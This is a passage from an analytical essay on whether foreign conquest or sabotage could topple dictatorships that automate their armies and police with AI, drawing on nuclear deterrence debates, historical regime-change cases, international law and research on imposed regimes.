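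Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could track missile submarines soon. They are small, have limited power, and cannot easily send messages through water without revealing themselves. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take an enormous number of sensors, and better AI would not solve the problem of powering them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by the researcher Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least twenty years. But he also warns that the US Navy was surprisingly good at following Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic.

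Critics of Lieber and Press have also concentrated on submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the two had given no valid technical reason to think America's submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection is a good one, but it does not help a small dictatorship very much. Even if Lieber and Press are wrong about the United States, they could be right about North Korea, which has no fleet of quiet submarines that can hide in the Pacific for months and relies mainly on launchers inside a country smaller than Greece.

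### Missile defence and attacks on command networks

If a disarming strike destroyed nearly all of an arsenal, missile defences would need to stop only the few missiles that survived. Lalwani thinks American defences could probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do much worse against many at once. They would have less than half an hour to detect the missiles, work out their paths and hit them as they travelled at about twenty times the speed of sound, despite dummy warheads meant to confuse the interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

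In reply, Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for the country that leads in AI. Interceptors would then be cheap enough to put tens of thousands of them in orbit. If a new missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to counter each new missile. Pimpale illustrates the change with a $100,000 interceptor.

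The example goes well beyond the prediction, because cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring its cost down to the missile's, and even that looks difficult on the evidence Pimpale gives. At two American rocket companies, production and launches make up 31 to 51% of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. That is possible, since production includes engineering work and some components cost far more than their materials, but factories and suppliers would have to change as fast as software.

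A superpower may not need such a large reduction against a poor country, because it can afford to spend ten times as much on each interceptor as its enemy spends on each missile. A more serious problem is that all the interceptors can fail for the same reason, since dummy warheads that fool one interceptor's software can probably fool the rest. A regime could also avoid missile defences by smuggling in a bomb by ship, or threaten a nearby city such as Seoul, which a shield over California would not protect.

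Winter-Levy is least sure that the defender will win against cyberattacks. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 separate systems, and other nuclear powers presumably have flaws in theirs that AI could find. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, but hackers might interfere with the messages going in and out. Delaying them by an hour could give an attacker time to find the remaining launchers. But countries guard their nuclear networks unusually well, use different equipment as backups, and keep some of it off digital networks entirely. An intruder also has to stay inside the network until the attack begins, and a country that discovers one might treat it as the start of a nuclear war.

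Automatic retaliation makes such an attack riskier still, because cutting a ruler's communications might itself trigger a launch. But if a regime automated its nuclear forces with the same software as its army, an attacker would have a chance to disable both at once, and there would be no launch crews who could decide to fire on their own. A careful ruler would therefore keep his nuclear weapons on separate, older equipment with human crews. He would then still depend on a few officers, whom a foreign government could try to bribe or frighten.

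### An attack that nobody can rehearse

An attacker can practise hitting one silo or following one submarine, but it cannot test an attack on an entire arsenal without starting a war. Any model it builds of the enemy's networks is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it. Lalwani asks how a president would react to an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably wonder whether China had fooled the system.

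Doubt of this kind can matter more than the accuracy of the weapons. Return to the arsenal of 50 warheads, and suppose that the attacker's AI puts each warhead's chance of getting through at 0.1%. If the AI is right, the chance that at least one arrives is about 5%. But suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that decoys have fooled it, and that each warhead then has a 10% chance of arriving. At least one would almost certainly get through. Taking both possibilities together, the chance is about 14%:

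0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 99.5% ≈ 14%

More than two-thirds of this risk comes from the possibility that the AI is wrong. More accurate missiles would hardly reduce it. The attacker would need a way to know when the enemy had deceived the AI, and a skilled enemy would try to hide the deception.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker must destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Those who accept the classic theory of mutual assured destruction think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still ruin the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They have a point about a war that has already begun or cannot be avoided, but their argument is much weaker as a reason to invade a distant dictatorship, where the alternative is to leave the dictator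 in power and lose no cities.

Very fast progress in AI could upset these conclusions, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge. That depends on whether the leading country can turn better AI into usable weapons before other countries adapt. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond, but it might not notice that an enemy had found a better way to analyse data the enemy already collected. The enemy could then have a brief opportunity to attack that the rival did not know about. Its armed forces would still have to plan the attack, though, and its leaders would have to trust a method only a few months old. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, and never used that advantage to destroy the Soviet programme.

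Horowitz reviews both sides and finds too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more likely. Pimpale is more confident, but the argument depends on cheap production, good surveillance and effective defences arriving at the same time. Large arsenals with submarines will probably still deter attack. A small arsenal that relies on trucks and a few tunnels could become vulnerable within a decade or so to a country with a big lead in AI, if the defender does not react.

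A regime that feared this might become more dangerous to confront. It could build more warheads, put them on higher alert, give more officers permission to fire, or try to sabotage its rival's AI projects. Defense Priorities describes a worry that small nuclear states would "go early and go massively" in a crisis because they might lose their weapons if they waited. Horowitz expects countries that doubt their second-strike capability to take greater risks with automation. So better tools for a disarming strike can raise the chance of nuclear use even if they work, since the regime may fire before the attacker is ready.

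The regime might instead be the one with the lead in AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives advanced AI, whoever builds it first will not rule the world. A nuclear-armed dictatorship with the best AI could not then dictate to other nuclear powers, and they could not overthrow it either.

### Regimes without a bomb or a nuclear-armed ally

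For a dictatorship with no nuclear protection, *p* is zero, so only the losses expected in a conventional war deter an invader. If the invader could reduce those losses by sending machines instead of soldiers, even a modest gain could justify a war. Most dictatorships are in this position. Even if they automated their police and armies, they would still have reason to fear any much stronger state that wanted to remove them.

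Such a regime could look for a nuclear-armed protector. North Korea has an old treaty with China and a newer one with Russia that Han regards as a military alliance in practice. Iran signed a partnership treaty with Russia in 2025, but the treaty did not oblige Russia to defend Iran, and Russia did not fight for it. Even a formal promise is less reliable than having one's own nuclear weapons, because the protector would have to risk its own cities to defend another country's dictator. A ruler who no longer needed his generals could also become dependent on a foreign government that could withdraw its guarantee whenever he displeased it.

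The ruler could also try to build a nuclear bomb, and AI might change how dangerous the attempt was for him. Israel killed a number of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025, but a programme in which AI did most of the design work would have fewer scientists to kill or recruit as spies. It would still need uranium, large buildings, a lot of electricity and specialised equipment, much of it from abroad. Better analysis of satellite images and trade records could help outsiders find these earlier. Unless he could buy a finished weapon, he would still be open to attack for some years while he built one, as Iran was.

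## Whether any outside state would act

Foreign armies have seldom overthrown a dictator because of how he treated his own people. In four of the five conquests between 1945 and 2003, the regime or a group it sheltered had first attacked another country. In the fifth, the United States said it feared what Iraq might do later. A dictator who was cruel at home but left other countries alone might never face an invasion. Automated armies could make governments more willing to intervene, since fewer of their own people would die, but such armies would help conquerors as well as liberators. If one regime came to dominate the world, no outside state could stop it, so its rivals have a reason to act before then.

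### What set off the five conquests

| Regime | What set off the war | Earlier abuses that led to no invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | German attacks on Poland, the Soviet Union and other countries | Persecution of Jews and political opponents from 1933 |
| Japan | Attacks on Pearl Harbor and on European colonies in Asia | Police repression in Japan and Korea |
| Uganda | Seizure of Tanzania's Kagera area | Tens of thousands of killings, at least, from 1971 |
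| Afghanistan | The September 11 attacks | Massacres, and the exclusion of women from school and work |
| Iraq | American fear of future attacks | The killing of at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988 |

Hitler's government took away German Jews' citizenship in 1935. Delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, France, in July 1938 to discuss Jewish refugees, but almost all the countries declined to take many more. Britain and France declared war only after Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. The Soviet Union joined the war against Germany when Hitler invaded it in June 1941, and the United States joined when he declared war on it that December.

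The United States did not intervene at first even when Japan attacked other countries. Japanese troops killed huge numbers of Chinese civilians from 1937, and American companies went on selling Japan oil for four years. The US government cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, and went to war after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Julius Nyerere of Tanzania came closest to fighting over repression. He refused to recognise Idi Amin's government, sheltered the president Amin had overthrown, and let Ugandan exiles launch an attack from Tanzania in 1972. But he did not send in his own army until 1978, after Amin had ruled for almost eight years and had seized the Kagera area and declared it part of Uganda.

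The Taliban had controlled Kabul for five years when al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in its attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. The United States had fired missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan in 1998, but in response to the bombing of two American embassies. It invaded after the Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, following the 2001 attacks.

Iraq is the most disputed case. In 1988, when Saddam Hussein's forces were killing Kurdish villagers, partly with chemical weapons, the United States was supporting him against Iran. In 2003 American officials argued that he still had such weapons and might use them or give them to terrorists. They were arguing for preventive war, an attack to stop a threat that may emerge later. Investigators found no stockpiles, and historians still disagree about how much other motives mattered, such as spreading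 democracy or showing American strength after September 11. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary and one of the war's strongest supporters, said in May 2003 that Saddam's treatment of Iraqis was a reason to help them, but not enough by itself to risk American lives on that scale.

The attacks of 2026 were similar. Iran carried out a mass killing of protesters in January, but the grounds that the United States and Israel gave in February included its missile programme and its support for terrorist groups, according to the German broadcaster DW. The killings may have made the decision easier. In Venezuela, Washington charged Nicolás Maduro with drug trafficking and then left his colleagues in office.

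Repression affects an invader's decision indirectly. It creates exiles who lobby for war and can help form a new government, and it leaves a dictator with less foreign support. Events inside a country have sometimes been the main reason for intervening. In 1994, American troops restored Haiti's elected president, whom the army had overthrown, and in 2011 NATO intervened in Libya, saying it was protecting civilians. Both regimes were weak, and the United States also wanted to stop Haitian refugees from sailing to Florida.

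Caution can protect a dictator from invasion, as it did Francisco Franco in Spain. Hitler and Mussolini had helped him win power, and he sent a division of volunteers to fight the Soviet Union, but he never formally entered the Second World War. In 1944 the Allies drove the Germans out of southern France and stopped at the Spanish border. In 1946 the United Nations recommended that its members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid, but by 1953 the United States was paying for military bases in Spain. Franco ruled until he died in 1975.

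Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical dictatorship attacks another country in 2% of years, that somebody able to defeat it responds half the time, and that this enemy overthrows the regime in a fifth of those wars. The yearly risk of conquest is then close to the post-war average:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%

If every invasion were provoked, a ruler who attacked others a tenth as often would face a 0.02% risk of conquest a year, or one conquest in 5,000 years. Some invasions are unprovoked, so the risk would be higher than that, but caution could still lower it enough for a regime to last many centuries.

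### Rulers with nobody to restrain them

A ruler who no longer needed anyone's cooperation might not be cautious about war. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that insiders in some dictatorships can hold the leader to account for his foreign policy, and that civilian officials in a ruling party are more sceptical of using force than officers in a military junta. In personalist (one-man) regimes, nobody can reliably restrain or remove a leader who is too willing to go to war. Such regimes also tend to select leaders who are comfortable with violence. Weeks found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

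Her comparison between civilians and officers is questionable because military regimes often emerge in countries whose neighbours already threaten their territory, so their location may explain why they get into more conflicts. Her point about personalist rulers matters more here, because automation could make almost any dictatorship personalist. A party leader whose colleagues can now vote him out would no longer have to listen to them if the police and army were machines that obeyed only him.

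However, only one of Weeks's two mechanisms, the absence of anyone to restrain the ruler, would clearly apply here. He might have risen through a party that rewards patience and administrative work, and automation would not give him Amin's temperament. The danger would grow with each succession, since nobody could block a reckless heir.

A ruler can also start a war, and even lose it, without losing his capital. When Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove his army out and stopped, and he ruled for another twelve years. Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since 2022, and no foreign army has tried to take Moscow. An aggressive ruler can attack countries that are too weak to overthrow him and have no strong allies. So Weeks gives a good reason to expect automated regimes to start more wars, but a weaker reason to expect those wars to end the regimes.

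### What the law forbids

A state that invaded another country purely to free its people would usually be breaking international law. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any State", as quoted in *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*. The Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and the Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace, as it did for Haiti and Libya. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, and two of them, Russia and China, are autocracies.

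The norm against conquering foreign territory protects dictatorships along with other states. The historian Dirk Moses argues in *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion* that the post-war order contained a fatal contradiction between this norm and the norm that states should prevent genocide and other atrocities. For example, Vietnam invaded Cambodia after repeated border raids and in 1979 overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had killed at least one and a half million people. China attacked Vietnam in response, and the UN General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat.

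The United States captured Maduro and struck Iran in 2026 without UN authorisation or congressional approval, as JURIST's *The US Helped Build the Rules-Based Order. Now It’s Breaking It* (2026) points out. UN special rapporteurs condemned the capture as a grave breach of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* calls the strikes an unequivocal violation of the Charter. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) warns that other countries could treat them as precedents.

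Lawyers disagree about whether such cases change the ban on the use of force. According to Opinio Juris' *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition on the Use* (2026), the Venezuelan operation could be a breach that leaves the ban intact, or other states' reactions to it could help create a new exception. Even before these operations, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, argued that President Trump's threats to take territory were undermining a principle dating from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. Muharemović (2026), in *Was the Prohibition of the Use of Force Ever Operationally Binding*, argues that the ban has always been valid law but has never stopped a great power that badly wanted to use force.

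History gives this view some support. The General Assembly condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the American invasion of Panama in 1989, but neither invader withdrew as a result. The law probably matters more to medium-sized states, which need trade, aid and diplomatic support from others. Vietnam, for example, was isolated for a decade because of its occupation of Cambodia. If that is right, the law mainly discourages a dictator's neighbours from intervening, and leaves him exposed to a few great powers that can ignore it.

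### Whether a norm or the cost of war prevents conquest

In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), the political scientist Mark Zacher described a norm against using force to change the borders between states. He argued that liberal democracies had come to see conquest as a cause of major wars and a violation of peoples' right to govern themselves. Tanisha Fazal also attributed the sharp fall in conquest after 1945 to a norm against it in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022). In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), she warned that this norm was crumbling.

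Neither version of the norm does much to protect a regime from an invader that does not want its land. Fazal notes that the United States sought to topple the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders unchanged. An invader that cannot keep territory without causing outrage may even prefer to install a friendly government.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, concludes that conquest declined because states avoid actions likely to cause a war, and that most of the evidence for the influence of a norm against conquest does not hold up when tested with better data. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small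 place, perhaps with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hoped that its owner would not fight over it.

The disagreement matters for automated regimes. If Zacher and Fazal are right, states might hold back from conquest even when machines reduced its losses and expense, as long as they believed in the norm. If Altman is right, the losses and expense of war have been the main deterrent, so reducing them should lead to more attempts to conquer whole countries. His evidence on small seizures is hard to reconcile with a strong general norm against taking land. It is less decisive about overthrowing governments, because his data cover only territory, and a norm could still help to explain why so few states try to conquer another entire country.

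### Powerful friends

A dictator can also discourage invaders by finding a stronger state to defend him. In October 1950 American-led forces captured Pyongyang, the capital of North Korea, which had invaded the South that June. China sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers, drove the Americans and their allies back, and saved the regime. Since then, most governments considering an attack on North Korea have had to ask whether they would also be fighting China.

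Protectors can help without going to war with the invader. Russia used its veto to block more than a dozen Security Council resolutions on Syria, and in 2015 its aircraft began bombing Bashar al-Assad's opponents, which kept him in power for nine more years. In late 2024, rebels took Damascus in less than two weeks while Russia was busy in Ukraine and Assad's other allies, Iran and Hezbollah, were weakened by fighting Israel. Russia gave Assad asylum but did not save his government. Friendly relations with Russia and China did not protect Maduro in January 2026 either.

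An automated regime might need less help from a foreign protector than Assad's did. His soldiers gave up quickly once they saw that no help was coming, but machines would keep fighting. The protector would still want something in return, such as bases, minerals or a say in policy.

A protector can also become the invader. Hafizullah Amin, the communist ruler of Afghanistan, repeatedly asked the Soviet Union for troops in 1979. When they arrived in December, they killed him in his palace and installed a rival communist. A foreign patron that supplied and maintained a dictator's machines might not need to send troops to remove him.

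### When the invader has machines too

A government needs its own people's cooperation to go to war. Soldiers have to fight, officers have to carry out orders, and in a democracy, voters and legislators have to tolerate the casualties and expense. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would hesitate to start wars they had to fight and pay for themselves, while a ruler who bore none of these burdens could go to war for trivial reasons.

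The American intervention in Libya in 2011 shows how a leader can need less consent for war when soldiers face less danger. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end American participation in hostilities after sixty days unless Congress approves it. President Obama continued the operation past that limit without approval. His administration argued that it did not amount to "hostilities" under the law, partly because the United States had no troops on the ground and faced little risk of casualties. A president with an army of robots could make the same argument about a full invasion.

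Low casualties do not guarantee consent, though. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of civilians, the British government asked parliament to support military action in principle. An air campaign would have risked few British lives, but memories of Iraq were fresh, and the House of Commons rejected the motion by 285 to 272. Voters may also object to an automated invasion because of its expense, the foreign civilians it would kill or the chance that a nuclear power would join in.

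The strongest reason to expect more humanitarian intervention is that leaders have often wanted to stop atrocities but have been unwilling to risk many of their own soldiers. In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, and no foreign government sent an army to stop them. The United States had withdrawn from Somalia that March, months after losing eighteen soldiers in a single battle. If it could have sent machines to Rwanda instead of soldiers, it might have done so. But machines would make it easier to go to war for any reason, and most governments that have overthrown foreign regimes were thinking mainly of their own security or influence.

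Robot armies might give dictators even more freedom to wage war than they give elected leaders. When Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, and he avoided another large public call-up for years, relying heavily on high pay to attract volunteers. With a robot army, he would not have needed recruits, and no one in the chain of command could have refused a dangerous order. In June 1999, the British general Michael Jackson refused his American superior's order to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo, which Russian troops had reached first, because he feared it could start a war with Russia.

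Automation could also give dictators new reasons for conquest. A modern economy depends heavily on skilled people, who may flee or work badly for an occupier. If machines could do their work, an invader would need mainly land, energy and minerals. A small automated dictatorship might then have to fear its larger neighbours even if no democracy cared what it did at home.

These changes would strengthen the external check in one sense, because more states would be willing to overthrow a regime. But the attackers would often be automated dictatorships themselves, and the regime they attacked would also find it easier to start wars. Ordinary people would be more likely to die in an invasion without necessarily being more likely to gain freedom.

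### A regime with no outside

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, George Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it allows a strong and discontented middle group to emerge, or it loses the will to govern. A group that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently. The novel's three superstates no longer face the first danger because each is unconquerable, according to a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib.

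Caplan discusses this problem in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts on Econlib (2005), he begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin died, and China allowed people more normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism has to be brief or the world has been lucky.

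Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader remains committed to it, and that contact with freer countries tends to weaken that commitment. A regime that cut its future leaders off from the outside world would protect their beliefs but fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves this succession problem and political moves towards world government, which would remove the rivals. On Econlib (2008) he quotes his own estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork.

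Caplan argues that foreign countries threaten a dictatorship mainly by showing its elite that people can live differently and by forcing the regime to keep up. AI could weaken this pressure long before anyone formed a world government. A regime whose AI systems did its research would not need to send its brightest young officials abroad, and a ruler who passed authority to software would not have to worry that his successor had lost faith in the regime. Rivals could still invade, but their example would have little effect.

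If invasion were the only remaining danger, and its risk stayed at the post-war average, a regime would still have only about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years:

e^(−0.0022 × 1,000) ≈ 0.11

A dictatorship with no foreign rivals left would face no risk of foreign conquest. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider such a situation in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). By AGI (artificial general intelligence), they mean AI that can do essentially all the mental work that humans can. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued them competently for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift as people die and are replaced, but digital systems can store many copies of their goals and compare them to correct errors.

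Their argument about outside disruption assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create an institution and give it the power to defend itself. Such an institution could plausibly survive for a very long time, since no remaining rival could match it. But an automated dictatorship in one country would face rivals with every reason to refuse such an agreement. The argument therefore shows what a dictator would gain by eliminating all independent states, but offers much less evidence about whether he could. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks domination of the world by one totalitarian power is unlikely, though possible.

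### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

If a rival might become unconquerable, a government has reason to act while it still can. Waiting makes sense when a dictatorship may collapse or reform by itself, but it is dangerous when the next few years of AI progress could make conquest permanently impossible. Similar reasoning led to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons the invading governments feared.

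*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an alternative to invasion called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, if one country tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every government would expect this, none would try. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks. Missile strikes on data centres would be a last resort.

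Sabotage can delay a dangerous programme. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment machines. Iran replaced them and did not go to war over the attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply to critics that they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. This is only partly reassuring, since they also propose ways to make deterrence based on threats of attack stable, and a threat works only if others believe the government will carry it out.

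Detection is an obvious difficulty. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and to be able to sabotage them. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot tell what software is running inside it. Suppose that one suspected project in ten is really close to a dangerous breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies judge 90% of both dangerous and harmless projects correctly. Out of 100 projects, they would raise the alarm about nine dangerous ones and nine harmless ones:

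10 × 0.9 = 9 and 90 × 0.1 = 9

Half of all attacks would then hit projects that posed no such danger, and the tenth dangerous project would continue undisturbed.

Rival states would also find it hard to decide what progress should trigger an attack. AI improves through many releases and experiments, none of which may look worth fighting over, whereas a nuclear test is a single unmistakable event. A government could advance in small steps and stop briefly whenever its rivals protested, much as the territorial challengers Altman describes take places too small to provoke a war. Rivals that acted too early would be threatening force over ordinary commercial research, but if they waited too long, the project might already be able to defend itself.

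The risk of escalation is the most serious objection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable large, state-backed projects would be to cyberattacks. If they became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The United States and China, which have the largest AI projects, both have nuclear weapons. Bombing one of their data centres would be a direct attack on a nuclear power, and its government might expect more attacks to follow.

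MAIM would be better at preventing world domination than dictatorship. If it worked, several powerful states would survive and could still threaten one another, so the world would avoid the situation Caplan fears. But it would protect dictatorships from democracies as much as the reverse. A ruler also would not need superintelligent AI to automate his police. He might be able to do it with systems that many countries already owned, and no rival would start a war to stop him from buying them.

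## What replaces a regime overthrown from outside

Conquest usually destroys the regime in power, but the country often gets another dictatorship or a civil war. Of the five conquests between 1945 and 2003, only those of Germany and Japan led to stable democracy, and only the west of Germany had it before 1990. The Taliban returned to power twenty years after the United States helped drive them out. Past conquerors needed local people to run the country, which gave those people some bargaining power. A conqueror who captured a working system of automated policing might not need them.

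### Civil war and violent removal

In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes used statistics to compare the countries in his 120 cases with countries where no foreign state had removed the government. He found that foreign-imposed regime change raised the chance of civil war and of the next leader losing power violently. It did not reduce the chance of later conflict between the intervening state and the target.

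Downes wrote in a 2011 essay, excerpted by Bunk as *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, that more than 40% of target countries had a civil war within ten years. His later book puts the figure at about a third. Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that opponents removed nearly half of all imposed leaders by force. Many of the countries were already weak or divided, so these figures do not show how much of the violence would have happened anyway.

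Downes thinks one cause of later fighting is the collapse of the defeated army, which leaves thousands of armed men with no job and a grievance. Vietnam defeated the Khmer Rouge's army within weeks of invading Cambodia, but Pol Pot and many of his fighters escaped to the Thai border and fought on for a decade.

Paul Bremer, the American administrator in Iraq, probably made things worse when he formally disbanded the army in May 2003, and many people blame him for the insurgency. Downes replies that the army had already fallen apart, according to *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), a review of his book in Responsible Statecraft. He is right about the timing, but the Americans could have called the soldiers back and paid them.

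Other researchers put more weight on damage to the state. *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (Peic and Reiter) found that regime change led to civil war almost only when it came through a war between states and also changed the country's political institutions. *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (Reiter 2011) explains that a government that cannot supply water and electricity loses support, and one without police or soldiers cannot suppress rebels. In Iraq, the occupiers dismissed members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs, which disrupted electricity and water supplies.

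Reiter reports that regime change after a war between states makes civil war about eight times as likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's normal risk is 1.5% a year, which gives it a 7% chance of civil war within five years. If the yearly risk rose eightfold to 12%, the chance within five years would be almost half:

1 − 0.88^5 ≈ 0.47

Downes finds that civil war after an overthrow is most likely when the intervener replaces only the leader, but Peic and Reiter find that it hardly ever happens unless institutions change too. Their result depends on how they measure institutional change, since the link with civil war was no longer statistically significant when they tried another measure. Their argument about war damage is easier to accept because it does not depend on that measure.

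### A leader with two masters

Downes's other explanation is that an imposed leader has to satisfy both the foreign government that put him in power and the people he rules. He calls this the problem of competing principals. If the leader does what his patron wants, his own people may overthrow him, but if he does what they want, the patron may cut off his support or remove him.

A leader's policies might range from 0 (everything the patron wants) to 10 (everything the public wants). If the patron will remove him for going above 4 and the public will rebel if he goes below 6, no policy is safe. If the patron would tolerate anything up to 7, the leader could survive by staying between 6 and 7.

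Guatemala's leaders had this problem after a US-backed coup in 1954. The new president, Carlos Castillo Armas, reversed a popular land reform, and an assassin killed him in 1957. A later president, Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, let the CIA train Cuban exiles in Guatemala for an invasion of Cuba, which angered many of his officers. Some of them rebelled in November 1960, and the civil war that followed lasted 36 years and killed about 200,000 people.

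Other imposed leaders have turned against their patrons. In 1997 Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire. Many Congolese saw Kabila as a Rwandan puppet, and in July 1998 he ordered Rwandan troops to leave. Rwanda invaded again within days. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2016) uses this case to illustrate its finding that most foreign-imposed regime changes either fail to reduce the risk of military disputes between the intervening state and its target or increase it.

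Reiter and two colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied wars between states since 1914 and found that peace lasted longer when the winner had imposed a new regime on the loser. The two results may be compatible, because Downes and O'Rourke include covert operations such as the coup in Guatemala, whereas Reiter's study covers only the aftermath of wars. A country whose army has just lost a war is too weak to start another. But peace between the two states does not mean that the people of the defeated country are free.

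### Whether invasion brings democracy

*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes 2013) examines seventy foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. On average, these countries were no more likely to become stable democracies than similar countries that outsiders had left alone. The researchers' Belfer Center summary for policymakers, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, reports that intervening democracies did no better than intervening dictatorships at establishing democracy. Interveners who removed a leader but kept his institutions had the worst results. Sponsoring elections and building new institutions helped only in countries where conditions already favoured democracy.

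The hardest part of such a study is deciding what to compare these countries with, because invaders do not choose their targets at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all rich dictatorships and a tenth of poor ones become democratic whatever foreigners do. If occupiers build new institutions in ten countries, eight of them rich, about four will become democratic:

8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 4.2

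If only a fifth of other dictatorships are rich, about 18% of the whole group will become democratic. The occupiers will seem to have more than doubled the chance of democracy, although they had no effect. If they had mostly invaded poor countries, they would seem to have reduced that chance.

Monten and Downes dealt with this problem by matching each country where outsiders had removed the leader with countries that resembled it in wealth, ethnic diversity and other important respects. Peceny (2014) reports in *Article Review 26* that institution-building was strongly associated with democracy across all 6,618 observations, but that the association was much weaker after matching. It was then significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong about a tenth of the time.

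Matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured, such as how skilled the local politicians were. Peceny also thinks the choice of cases may have affected the result. The data leave out peace settlements that foreign troops enforced, as in Bosnia, and countries such as El Salvador where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise without removing its leader. Including these cases might make institution-building look better, though including failed attempts to overthrow governments might make it look worse.

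James Lee Ray, a political scientist who reviewed *Catastrophic Success*, objects instead that Downes should not have adjusted for factors that regime change may itself affect. For instance, if an invasion causes civil war by wrecking the economy, a researcher who compares only countries with equally damaged economies will miss part of the harm. This could make Downes's estimates of the harm too low, so the objection gives little reason to think regime change is safer than he says.

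The averages are good evidence that overthrowing a dictator does not usually produce democracy. They are weaker evidence about conquest followed by a long occupation, because there have been few such cases. According to a literature review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most military intervention, only 3 of 28 American regime changes led to a lasting democracy.

### What followed the five conquests

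| Country | What came next | Did the old regime return? | Did lasting democracy follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, west | Elected governments from 1949 | No | Yes |
| Germany, east | Communist dictatorship until 1989 | No | Not until 1990 |
| Japan | Elected governments under American occupation until 1952 | No | Yes |
| Uganda | Several short-lived governments, then civil war | No | No |
| Afghanistan | Weak elected governments and an insurgency | Yes, in 2021 | No |
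| Iraq | Insurgency, civil war and disputed elections | No | Partly |

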